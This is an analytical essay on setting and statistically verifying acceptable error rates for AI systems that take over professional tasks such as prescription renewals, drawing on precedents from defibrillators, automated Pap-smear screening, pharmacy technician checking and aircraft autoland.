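Coverage is the share of cases that a system decides itself instead of passing them to a human. A developer can lower a system's measured error rate by lowering its coverage.

Suppose 1,000 patients request prescription renewals, and 900 of the requests are routine and 100 are hard. The system errs in 1% of the routine cases and 20% of the hard ones, making 29 errors, a rate of 2.9%. If it passes every hard case to a doctor, it makes 9 errors in 900 decisions, and its error rate falls to 1% even though the software has not improved.

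Whether patients benefit depends on how often the doctors err in the hard cases. If they err in 10% of them, the clinic makes 19 errors in total, compared with 29 if it used the system alone. If they err in 30%, because the cases arrive in a rush with little context, the clinic makes 39, and patients would have been safer with the system alone.

Comparing the system's 1% with the doctors' 10% would also be wrong, because the system errs twice as often as the doctors on the hard cases. The comparison has to use the same cases for both. A fair report would give the share of cases the system decided, its error rate on those cases, and the error rate of the whole service.

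The example also assumes that the system can recognise hard cases. If it relies on its own confidence, it needs good discrimination. Otherwise it will pass some easy cases to the doctors and confidently decide some hard ones. A regulator could reduce this risk by listing cases the system must pass to the doctors, such as any involving a patient with kidney disease.

### When the answer key is wrong or disputed

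All of these measures need a reference standard, meaning the best available answer in each case. Developers often use a professional's decisions, but a system's rate of agreement with a professional does not measure how often it is correct. Suppose a doctor makes yes-or-no decisions and is right in 90% of cases, and a system agrees with her in 90%. If they disagree only where she is wrong, the system is right every time. If they disagree only where she is right, the system is right in 80% of cases and makes twice as many errors as she does.

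Written answer keys can be wrong too. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one of the benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues used. When the team dropped those tasks, the models' accuracy rose and their confidence looked better calibrated, because the faulty key had marked correct answers wrong. Errors can also inflate a system's score. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an evaluation in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks.

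On some tasks, professionals disagree about what a good answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health problems. They trained together for 90 minutes and then scored each reply on eight five-point scales. Their intraclass correlation coefficients, which estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor.

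That range covers more than safety. The highest figure is for active listening, and the lowest is for how clearly the reply stated the AI's limits. On the two scales that rated harm directly, the coefficient was 0.161 for likelihood and 0.186 for severity. The coefficient tends to be low when the replies are of similar quality, which may explain part of the result.

However, interviews with the psychiatrists show that much of the disagreement was about principle. One wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, and so gave 92% of the replies a score of 2 for stating their limits. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. More raters or a larger sample would not settle that dispute, and averaging the scores would produce a standard that neither psychiatrist holds.

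Agreement can be much better when the question is narrower. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, reports an agreement score of 0.77 among trained clinicians using its scoring guide, after its developers reduced the number of questions and arranged them as a sequence of steps. Wu and colleagues report that their doctors agreed on 95.5% of the actions they judged appropriate or inappropriate. But the researchers counted scores within three adjacent points on a nine-point scale as agreement, so two doctors could be counted as agreeing even if one rated an omission mildly harmful and the other rated it severely harmful. To compensate, the researchers called a harm severe only if all three doctors did.

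AI judges can each give consistent ratings and still disagree with one another. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared the VERA-MH test with clinicians' ratings. Each AI judge agreed with itself at 0.92 to 0.98 over five runs, but four different judges agreed with one another at only 0.78. A developer who reported the 0.92 to 0.98 range as evidence of accuracy would be mistaken, because it measures only how consistent each judge is with itself.

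Outcomes are a better reference standard than opinion when they are available, because a blood test can show whether a dose was too high regardless of what the prescriber thought. When they aren't available, an evaluation can accept several answers or use only cases on which experts agree. Using only those cases excludes many of the hard ones, so it too can make a system look more reliable than it is.

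### One fault repeated everywhere

A single AI system that replaces a thousand doctors repeats the same fault wherever the same conditions occur, whereas the doctors' occasional errors are largely scattered.

Suppose the doctors together renew 100,000 prescriptions a week and each errs independently in 1% of cases. They make about 1,000 errors a week and hardly ever more than 1,100. Then suppose one system takes over. In an ordinary week it errs in 0.5% of cases, which is 500 errors. But one week in 50, a faulty update makes it err in 25.5%, which is 25,500 errors. Its average over 50 weeks is the same as the doctors', 1,000 errors a week, but its worst week is more than 20 times as bad as theirs. The chance that a 12-week trial includes no faulty week is nearly four in five, and in that case the system would appear to make half as many errors as the doctors.

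Shared faults can also affect the same people repeatedly. If the system always mishandles a rare combination of drugs, the patients who take those drugs will face the same error every month. Asking the system again will not help them, whereas a patient with a careless doctor can at least see another one.

Doctors can also share errors, because they read the same guidelines and can all follow the same mistaken advice for years. Once someone finds a fault in an AI system, the developer can correct it everywhere at once, whereas doctors have to change their habits one by one.

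Using several different systems would reduce the risk if their errors differ. Wu and colleagues found that having one company's model review another's answer worked better than having a model review its own, by 2.6 percentage points overall, which suggests that the models' errors only partly overlap. The less the errors overlap, the more a second check can catch. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that a human who misses 20% of hazards and an AI that misses 40% would together miss only 8% if their errors are independent. If the AI misses everything the human misses, they would still miss 20% together.

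### Choosing the comparator

A licence guarantees, at best, that its holder is minimally competent, so a developer can argue that a system should only have to match the weakest licensed doctor, whom the state already allows to prescribe. But that doctor treats a few thousand patients, while a system could treat millions, and if it performed only that well, it would lower the average quality of care. The loss could be large, since Chan and Chen found wide differences in performance within each profession.

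If a system replaces a typical mix of practitioners, requiring it to match the average practitioner keeps average quality from falling. A standard set by the best practitioners would sometimes keep out a system that improves on the care most people get, since few patients see the best doctor in the country.

A professional who uses AI sets a higher standard than one who does not, and increasingly a more realistic one. Wu and colleagues cite a survey in which 66% of American doctors said they used AI. They also ran a randomised study in which 101 generalist doctors wrote treatment plans for the specialist cases. Doctors did better with AI help, but still scored below many AI systems working alone, often because they left out good suggestions the AI had made. If they had adopted every suggestion, they would have beaten the AI. The scoring rewarded thoroughness, which may have favoured machines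 over busy doctors. Still, a system could outperform an unaided doctor but fall short of what a doctor could achieve with its help.

Finally, the alternative may be no professional at all. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, worse than any model they tested. Judging a system against having no professional is reasonable for a remote clinic where none would otherwise be available, but it would be a poor reason to authorise the same system in a city full of doctors. Even in the remote clinic, this standard should not become permanent, since a cheap system could remove the pressure to hire anybody.

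In general, the fairest comparison is with the care people would otherwise get. Because that care varies by place, a regulator might authorise the same system in some places and not others.

### How often professionals err

Radiologists' miss rates are well studied, but published error rates for reserved tasks outside imaging are less complete, and some are high. Research cited in *The Institutional Window* (2026) found that human therapists gave unsafe responses in 7% of crisis scenarios, compared with about 20% for counselling chatbots. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* cites clinical studies in which diagnostic error rates were 22% without AI support and 12% with it. Psychiatric risk assessment looks worse, since a meta-analysis cited by Jafari and colleagues found that clinicians predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance.

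These figures measure different things, so none of them can set the acceptable error rate for another task. A prescribing system that made a dangerous error in 22% of cases would be intolerable even if diagnosticians err that often. Where human performance is close to chance, as in predicting suicide risk, a machine's better performance is weak evidence that anyone should act on its predictions, which matters particularly for psychiatric detention.

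### Surveys of acceptable error

Some people want machines to meet a stricter error limit than humans. For *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (2023), Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues polled staff at one Danish radiology department after a new AI system misread its first patient's knee X-ray. On average, the 44 people in the analysis would accept errors in 11.3% of knee reports from humans but only 6.8% from AI. The informal phone poll took place at a morning meeting and included secretaries as well as radiologists. The researchers excluded one person who would have let the AI err in 80% of cases. Including that answer would narrow the gap, to roughly 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI.

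Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025) surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists and trainees for *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*. For AI that helps dermatologists with diagnosis, 52% wanted it to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist. Only 38% wanted the same accuracy from AI that non-specialists would use to screen for melanoma. The response rate among invited dermatologists was just 16%, but the difference is sensible because non-specialists' patients would otherwise get less expert care.

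A larger and more representative survey gives less support to a double standard. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, questioned 3,086 people in Germany about credit scoring, reoffending, job applications and healthy living. Respondents expected algorithms to err in about 20% to 30% of cases and would accept only 5% to 7%. On every topic except credit scoring, the survey randomly asked some respondents about human experts instead of algorithms, and their answers did not differ consistently. People over 29 tolerated slightly more errors from humans, and younger people tolerated more from algorithms.

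Such percentages are hard to use as limits because respondents may not see what they imply. On average, the German respondents would accept a credit-scoring system that caught 20 of 21 people who would default and wrongly flagged 58 of 979 who would not. About three quarters of the people it flagged would not default, which is probably not what respondents had in mind.

Patients give mixed answers. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more willing to forgive a radiologist than a machine for missing a cancer. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients with eye disease ranked different ways of deciding on further treatment. They cared far more about the error rate and whether the result was checked than about whether a human or an AI made the decision.

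*Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standard* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) argues for the opposite double standard, which would allow machines to be less accurate than humans on grounds of cost-effectiveness and speed. The argument is persuasive when a slightly less accurate answer today prevents more harm than a better one in six months, but it is much weaker when a doctor is available the same day.

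The best argument for treating machines more strictly came from two of the Swedish women, who pointed out that an AI's errors could be catastrophic because they are systematic, while one radiologist can miss only a few cancers in a day. That is a reason to limit the harm a single fault can do before somebody stops it. A stricter limit on the average error rate would not do this. The prescribing system in the earlier example could halve its errors in ordinary weeks and still make 25,500 in the week of the faulty update.

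## How much testing shows that a system is reliable enough

Suppose a regulator decides that a prescribing system may make a seriously wrong decision in at most one case in 1,000. The developer tests the system on 250 cases, and experts find no serious errors. This is weak evidence that the system meets the standard, because a system that made serious errors five times as often as the regulator allows would pass the same test more than a quarter of the time.

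### The rule of three

If a system errs with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent, its chance of getting through n cases without an error is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would make the clean run less than 5% likely, so the highest value they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

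Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system makes no errors in n test cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With no errors in 250 cases, the size of a review in Utah's trials of prescribing by AI, the bound is 1.2%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 cases without an error.

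Here, 95% confidence means that if a system's true error rate is above the limit, a test of this size will wrongly pass it at most 5% of the time. The probability that a system that passed has a true error rate below the limit also depends on how good such systems usually are, so it may not be 95%.

A single error in 3,000 cases raises the bound to about 0.16%. To reach 0.1% with one error, the developer would have needed roughly 4,700 cases. Good systems also often fail a test that allows no errors. A system that errs in one case in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. A larger test that allows a few errors is less likely to fail a good system, but the result is valid only if the tester fixes the test's size beforehand rather than continuing until the figures look right.

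### Deaths on the road

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, used the exact form of this rule to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had a death rate no higher than this, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

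That was the most favourable case, since it assumed no deaths. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of proving that they were safer. If the cars were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles. The death rate from human driving also fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013, so the cars might have to beat a better standard by the time the test ended. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars.

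By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in several American cities without a human driver. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on comparable roads, a statistically significant difference. In a separate study of about 50 million miles, described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Waymo still does not have enough miles to test deaths separately, because at the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over 271.3 million miles.

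RAND's arithmetic was right about deaths, but useful evidence still accumulated. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, and the difference from human drivers turned out to be very large, so it could be detected much sooner. Most of the evidence came from carrying paying passengers, not from testing before release.

A prescribing trial could likewise count dangerous prescriptions instead of waiting for deaths. This works only if the system's dangerous prescriptions are about as likely to kill as a doctor's.

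### Showing that a system is no worse than a professional

A non-inferiority test checks whether a system is worse than doctors by more than a tolerable amount agreed in advance, called the non-inferiority margin. A system exactly as good as doctors can pass this test, although no trial could prove that it is better than they are. The test also doesn't require proof that two error rates are exactly equal, which no trial can provide. Finding no significant difference is not enough to pass, because a small trial can miss a real difference.

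If Δ is the margin, the test starts from the hypothesis that

system's error rate − doctors' error rate ≥ Δ

and the developer has to produce evidence against it. The tester estimates the difference between the two error rates and calculates an upper confidence limit for it. If that limit is below Δ, the system passes. The convention in EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft on which consultation closed in May 2026, is a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. A treatment that is worse by exactly the margin then has a 2.5% chance of passing.

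Suppose doctors and the system both err in 1% of cases, and the margin is half a percentage point. The developer wants 90% power, meaning a 90% chance that a system as good as the doctors will pass. The number of cases needed in each arm of the trial is approximately

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.99] / 0.005²

which comes to about 8,300, or 16,600 in total. The numbers 1.96 and 1.28 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 2.5% error rate and the 90% power. The expression in square brackets measures how much chance affects the two error rates.

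If the system and the doctors each made 83 errors, the upper limit on the difference would be 0.30 percentage points and the system would pass. If the system made 100 errors and the doctors 83, the observed difference would be only 0.20 points, but the system would fail because the upper limit would be 0.52 points.

The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin to a quarter of a percentage point quadruples the trial to about 33,000 cases per arm. If the system were more accurate than the doctors, with an error rate of 0.5% against their 1%, about 1,600 cases per arm would be enough with the original half-point margin.

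Testing the system and the doctors on the same cases can also greatly reduce the number of cases needed, because only those where one is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. If half of each side's errors were shared, about 4,200 cases would be enough instead of 16,600. This only works for tasks where experts can score a decision without carrying it out, as they often can with prescription renewals.

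Careless work makes a non-inferiority trial easier to pass, though it usually makes a superiority trial harder to pass. Suppose the system errs in 1.6% of cases and doctors in 1%, a large enough difference that the system should fail. If the experts grading the decisions miss half of all errors, the measured rates are 0.8% and 0.5%, and the difference falls within the margin. EMA therefore expects companies to plan in advance how they will show that the trial could have detected a difference if one existed.

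### Who should set the margin

A margin of half a percentage point would permit 50,000 additional errors across ten million renewals a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are and what patients get in return, such as same-day renewal. A statistician can calculate how many test cases each margin requires, but has no special authority to say how many additional errors patients should tolerate.

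Developers benefit from a wide margin and doctors who might lose work benefit from a narrow one, so a public body should set the margin after consulting both groups and, above all, the patients who will bear the errors. EMA recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, particularly where clinical evidence is sparse, and requires the trial's protocol to state the margin before the trial begins. If a trial of feasible size cannot exclude an important difference, EMA wants the company to admit that it cannot show what it hoped to, rather than pick "an arbitrary achievable margin".

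Drug companies also cannot justify a wider margin by saying they expect their product to be more convenient. They have to demonstrate the convenience, and the regulator then weighs it against any loss of effectiveness. The same rule would suit AI systems, whose developers will often argue that speed and low cost make up for a few more errors.

A margin chosen for one error rate can be much too wide for another. If doctors err in 1% of cases, a margin of half a percentage point lets a system make one and a half times as many errors as they do. If the doctors turn out to err in only 0.2% of cases, the same margin lets it make three and a half times as many. The public body could prevent this by also setting a maximum ratio of the system's error rate to the doctors' rate.

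### Fixing the tolerable rate first

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose making this order of work a condition of approval for high-risk AI. They point out that neither the EU's AI Act nor the main US framework for managing AI risk gives a number for acceptable risk or a way to check that a system meets it. In their scheme, a public authority first sets δ, the highest tolerable failure rate, and ε, the range of conditions in which the system must stay within that rate. Engineers then test the system without needing to see its internal workings.

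They compare δ to a speed limit, which allows some accidents so that people can get around. Publishing δ before the test stops the developer from choosing a convenient standard afterwards, and lets anyone repeat the test and challenge the certificate. This part of the proposal is sound and would work with any of the tests described above.

The method proposed for the second stage is much less convincing. It uses a tool called RoMA, which takes an input the system has classified correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many randomly altered copies, for example by adding glare or simulating a scratched lens. For each copy, it records the highest confidence the system gave to a wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, the tester can use the curve to estimate how often the system would misread an altered copy. An extension, gRoMA, averages the estimates over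 many photographs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error.

The method starts from inputs the system got right, so it measures whether correct answers stay correct when the inputs change slightly, not how often the system gets the original inputs wrong. A prescribing system that mishandled every patient with kidney disease could get an excellent score, because the test would include none of those patients.

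The numbers are a further difficulty. Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an emergency braking system that may fail once in a billion hours, a limit borrowed from aviation, but they report no measured failure rate for it. They write that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate the sample size in advance. The calculation is

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

where 1 − α is the confidence level and t is the allowance for sampling error. With 99% confidence and an allowance of one in a billion, n is about 2.3 × 10^18 photographs, even if the system never misreads any of them. At a million photographs a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. (The limit is also per hour, while the method measures failures per altered photograph, so the developer would need to convert one into the other.) To show an error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 1.5 million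 clean cases where the rule of three requires 3,000. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is very conservative, but for rare failures it is unusable.

RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact calculations on small networks of about 300 artificial neurons. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but it provides almost no evidence about a rate of one in a billion. When language models are tested with random typing errors, their confidence scores often do not follow a normal distribution. In those cases, the method cannot support a certificate unless the tester narrows the conditions. A regulator of prescribing systems would do better to keep the first stage and use a random sample of real cases for the second.

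### Random checks after approval

The same arithmetic applies to auditors who check an approved system's decisions. If 1% of the decisions are seriously wrong, a random check of 50 has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of finding none of them, and a check of 100 has about a 37% chance. An auditor needs to check about 300 decisions for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the auditor recognises only half of the errors he sees, a check of 100 is about as likely to find one as a perfect check of 50.

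Small daily checks are much better at catching sudden failures. In the earlier example of a faulty update, the system's error rate jumped from 0.5% to 25.5% for a week. An auditor checking ten random decisions a day would have had about a 95% chance of finding an error on the first day. A regulator could reasonably require both a small check every day and a large one every few months.

Auditors can also find more errors with the same number of checks by checking risky decisions more often. Suppose 10% of decisions involve patients with kidney disease or several interacting drugs, and these contain 80% of the serious errors. If the overall rate of serious errors is 1%, the rate is 8% in the risky group and about 0.2% in the rest. An auditor who checks 40 decisions from the risky group and ten from the rest has a 3.5% chance of finding no serious errors, compared with 60% for one who checks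 50 decisions chosen at random.

The auditor then has to weight the results by each group's share of all decisions to estimate the overall error rate. Three errors among the 40 risky decisions and none among the other ten would give a raw rate of 6%. But the risky group, with an error rate of 7.5%, makes up only a tenth of all decisions, so the estimate for the whole service is 0.1 × 7.5%, or 0.75%.

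This gain depends on knowing where the errors are. The drug manufacturer's tool underrated incidents at a packaging site, so an auditor who concentrated on the incidents it rated high risk would have missed those mistakes. Auditors should base the risk groups on something other than the system's own ratings and always choose some of the sample at random.

### Where practice departs from the formulas

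These calculations hold only if the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will handle, the cases are independent, and the error rate stays the same. Real tests tend to violate all three conditions. Waymo operates in cities that get little snow, and its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways because it has driven few miles on them. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the taxis travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Their record is strong evidence of how they perform on those roads but weak evidence of how they would perform in a Minnesota blizzard. A prescribing trial that recruits volunteers through an app will probably include too few frail or confused patients.

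Repeated cases can make a test look larger than it is. Suppose 3,000 error-free renewals come from 300 patients who each renewed the same drug ten times. If the system always gives the same answer to the same facts, each patient's nine later renewals add almost no evidence, and the upper bound on the error rate is nearer 1% than 0.1%.

Even a good random sample can include too few patients from a small group to show that the system is reliable for that group. If 2% of patients have kidney disease, a test of 3,000 patients includes only about 60 of them. Even if the system makes no errors in the test, its error rate for patients with kidney disease could still be 5%. A regulator who wanted to show that the error rate is at most 0.1% in each of ten groups would need 3,000 error-free cases from each group, or 30,000 in total.

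Rare catastrophic errors are even harder to rule out by testing. Showing that a system makes a fatal error in fewer than one case in 100,000 takes 300,000 cases without one, more than most trials could collect. The regulator therefore has to rely partly on other evidence, such as simulated emergencies and fixed rules that stop the system from prescribing certain drugs together. Simulations let testers try thousands of dangerous situations cheaply, but they can include only the dangers somebody has thought of.

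Even a large, representative test goes out of date. An unchanged system can have a higher error rate than it had in the trial after a new drug comes onto the market, a clinic starts serving a nursing home, or patients learn which answers get them the prescription they want.

### What an update does to the evidence

When a developer changes the model, the earlier results no longer describe the system in use. A developer that updates every month and has experts check 1,000 cases a month can never get the bound for the current version below 0.3%, even after years of clean results. Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software releases because dividing them would leave too little data for each. This is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but the average could hide a bad release, so Waymo also assesses each new release separately, against criteria that don't require waiting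 for crashes.

Levy and Perl would require every material update to be tested against the same δ and ε and certified again. For many paper-based tasks this need not be very expensive, because the developer can run the old test cases through the new version and have experts review only those where the decision has changed. This does not work if the system interviews patients, because the new version might ask different questions.

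Reusing cases also lets the developer adjust the system to the test. An outside body can reduce this risk by keeping the cases secret and adding new ones regularly. It should also count how many versions a developer submits. Suppose every version has an error rate of 0.1%, right at the limit. Each has about a 5% chance of handling 3,000 fresh cases without an error, but if the developer submits 20 versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

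Each version should also have to match the original human comparator. If a regulator compared each update only with the previous version and allowed the error rate to rise by half a percentage point each time, four updates could raise it from 1% to 3% without any of them failing.

Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, and regulation designed from the start to change as results came in. A regulator could limit how many decisions a prescribing system makes according to how much evidence there is. After 3,000 cases without a serious error, another 30,000 decisions would involve about 30 serious errors if the true rate were at the upper bound of 0.1%. If those 30,000 had no serious errors either, the bound would fall to about 0.01%, and the next 300,000 decisions would again involve about 30 if the true rate were at the new bound. But experts would have to check all 30,000 decisions to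 justify expanding to 300,000, since finding no serious errors in a random 3,000 of them would only halve the bound.

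## Standards set when earlier reserved tasks passed to machines or assistants

Regulators have let machines or less qualified people take over expert tasks before. Four cases show what evidence they accepted: defibrillators that decide whether a patient needs a shock, a machine that cleared cervical smears, pharmacy technicians who check each other's work, and aircraft that land themselves.

### Defibrillators

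In ventricular fibrillation the heart quivers instead of pumping, and an electric shock may restore a normal rhythm. Deciding whether to give a shock used to require someone trained to read the heart's electrical trace. An automated external defibrillator (AED) reads the trace itself and tells a bystander whether to press the shock button, and some models deliver the shock without a button press. Both types are used autonomously, because no professional reviews the case first.

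In 1997, the American Heart Association (AHA) published performance goals for the software that automated external defibrillators (AEDs) use to detect heart rhythms. *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs* (Krauthamer, Gomatam and Tovar, 2010), a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains these goals. The AHA set a goal for each type of rhythm instead of one for overall accuracy. A device should detect more than 90% of cases of ventricular fibrillation. It should withhold a shock in more than 99% of cases of normal rhythm and more than 95% of cases where the heart has no electrical activity. The goal for normal rhythm is the strictest because a needless shock could disrupt a working heart. For the reference standard, the AHA recommended that three experts agree on the rhythm in each test recording.

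The proof required was modest. In a Philips manual, each goal has a lower figure in brackets beside it, apparently the minimum for the lower confidence limit. For normal rhythm, that figure is 97%. A device that makes no mistakes on 100 recordings has a one-sided 90% lower confidence limit of 97.7%, so it could pass without anyone having shown that it exceeds 99%.

The goals also depend on which patients the device is used on. Krauthamer and colleagues consider an AED with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among hospital patients in apparent cardiac arrest, 23% of whom need a shock, 96.4% of the shocks it advises would be correct. If only 1% of the patients needed a shock, more than half would be wrong. Manufacturers therefore restrict AEDs to people who are unresponsive, are not breathing normally and have no pulse, and a bystander has to judge whether someone meets these criteria.

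One manufacturer tested its software in stages, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018). The device at first only classified heart rhythms, but in a later randomised phase it could also deliver shocks. Across 117 patients, it detected all 92 episodes that needed a shock and wrongly flagged six of the 1,071 that did not. The company excluded the first 15 patients because it had changed the algorithm after studying them.

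The AHA's tests used clean recordings, but chest compressions distort the ECG trace. In *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal Prior to AED Shock*, a commercial algorithm detected every case of ventricular fibrillation in clean recordings but only 72% of cases in recordings with compression noise. Conventional AEDs avoid the problem by having rescuers pause compressions while the device analyses the rhythm.

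*Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) studied a defibrillator that also analyses the heart rhythm during chest compressions. If it detects a rhythm that needs a shock, it prompts the rescuer to pause and checks again. Among 285 patients in Paris, the device met the AHA's goals, with a sensitivity of 94.9% for ventricular fibrillation.

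That figure is probably too high. The study, some of whose authors work for the manufacturer, enrolled only patients for whom the device had advised a shock at the first analysis, so it left out anyone whose fibrillation the device had missed then. In the two-step checks that followed, sensitivity was 91.4%. The study also reports 100% specificity for normal rhythm, with a lower confidence limit of 100%, but this is based on 16 analyses, which can rule out only a specificity below about 87% even when all are correct.

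Changes to approved devices caused more problems than the original standard. The FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillator Systems* (2015) moved these defibrillators to the agency's strictest approval process. It explained that manufacturers had not been required to report many of the design and manufacturing changes that later led to recalls. Manufacturers now need approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

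### Cervical smears released without human review

Laboratory staff screen cervical smears, or Pap smears, for abnormal cells that may become cancer. US rules limit their workload and require checks for cells they miss. Under the cytology standard in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Before reporting negative cases, the laboratory must rescreen at least 10% of them. When a patient is found to have cancer or a high-grade abnormality, it must also review any of her negative slides from the previous five years that it still holds.

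The FDA first approved the AutoPap machine in September 1995, but only to recheck slides that people had already screened. A year later the agency's advisers recommended against letting AutoPap screen slides first and asked for prospective studies comparing it with human review, The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reported. AutoPap's maker later presented a trial of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, and the advisers voted 8–0 in favour of allowing this use.

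In May 1998, the FDA allowed AutoPap, an automated reader of cervical cytology slides, to identify up to 25% of the slides it successfully processed as needing "no further review", according to the approval republished in BEUDAMED's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*. AutoPap also had to select at least 15% for a second manual review. Laboratories could not use it on slides they had marked as high risk, and could use it on only one type of slide preparation until a separate approval added another.

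*The AutoPap System for primary screening in cervical cytology* (Wilbur, Prey and colleagues, 1998) describes the trial. Staff first screened every slide in the usual way and rescreened a random 10%. AutoPap then ranked the same slides. The lowest-ranked quarter went to the archive. Staff screened the rest with the machine's scores in front of them and rescreened the highest-ranked slides. Experts settled the cases where the two methods disagreed. The AutoPap method was significantly better at finding abnormal slides and equivalent at finding unsatisfactory ones.

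The trial compared two ways of running a laboratory, not a machine with a person. If AutoPap's rankings helped staff find 20 abnormal slides they would otherwise have missed, but the machine archived five they would have caught, the laboratory would find 15 more abnormal slides overall. The women whose five slides were archived would be worse off. A regulator might reasonably accept that trade-off, but it should look separately at errors among the archived slides. The trial also could not show how many abnormal slides both methods missed, because experts examined only the slides on which the methods disagreed.

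The 10% rescreening rule applies to cases that qualified people read as negative, so it does not appear to cover slides that only the machine had cleared. The five-year review does cover them, but it reveals a mistake only after the patient has developed serious disease. A regulator would need to separately require a random check of machine-cleared slides.

Kaiser's laboratory adopted AutoPap after its own lengthy study, according to CAP Today's *How Pap test automation is playing out*. With many later devices, people still read the slides but worked faster. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that the FDA set daily limits of 200 slides for one such device and 170 for another. Gill (2012), a cytology consultant, argued in *Automated Cytology Workload* that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but that changing the limits was not enough.

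A newer system uses a neural network but has less authority than AutoPap had. It selects images from a slide that may hold 100,000 cells, and the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* requires qualified staff to review all the selected images and make the diagnosis. However, they might never look at an abnormal cell that the algorithm failed to select.

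### Technicians who check other technicians

Hospital pharmacies often send medicines to wards in cassettes of single doses. A technician fills the cassette, and traditionally a pharmacist checks it. Klammer and Ensom (1994) questioned this practice in *Pharmacy Technician Refill Checking*, because several trials had found that technicians checked cassettes at least as accurately as pharmacists. Some authorities kept the check reserved for pharmacists. Alaska, for example, does not let technicians "make a final check", according to a comparison of state rules by the California State Board of Pharmacy (2022).

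California first allowed an experiment, after two hospitals in Los Angeles County asked the state pharmacy board to waive its rules so that they could compare technicians with pharmacists at checking unit doses. *Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in checking unit dose medication* reports that the hospitals measured the pharmacists' accuracy before training and certifying the technicians. This gave them a measured human baseline, which many professions still lack.

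Accuracy can be a misleading measure of checking. If 998 of every 1,000 doses are already correct, somebody who approves all of them without looking is 99.8% accurate. A useful test has to measure what share of the errors the checker catches, and the simplest way to do this is to plant errors among the doses. Only two of ten early trials reported this figure. In those two, technicians did about as well as pharmacists, catching 97% of errors while pharmacists caught 94%.

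In a Wisconsin pilot described in *Advancing Community Pharmacy Practice*, specially validated technicians took over a small part of the pharmacist's job, verifying that a colleague had supplied the right product. The pharmacist remained responsible for whether the prescription suited the patient. Whether a product matches the order has a clear answer, so almost any competent person can settle a dispute about it. The pilot is therefore a good precedent for letting software check tablets against a prescription, but a weak one for letting it decide what to prescribe.

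### Automatic landing and the one-in-a-billion figure

British authorities required automatic landing to be about ten times as safe as landing by human pilots. In the usual account, pilots had a fatal accident in roughly one landing in a million, and the authorities asked that automatic landing cause no more than one in ten million landings.

The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which US and European authorities apply to aircraft systems generally, also comes from past accidents. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Officials assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the risk equally among them:

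10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

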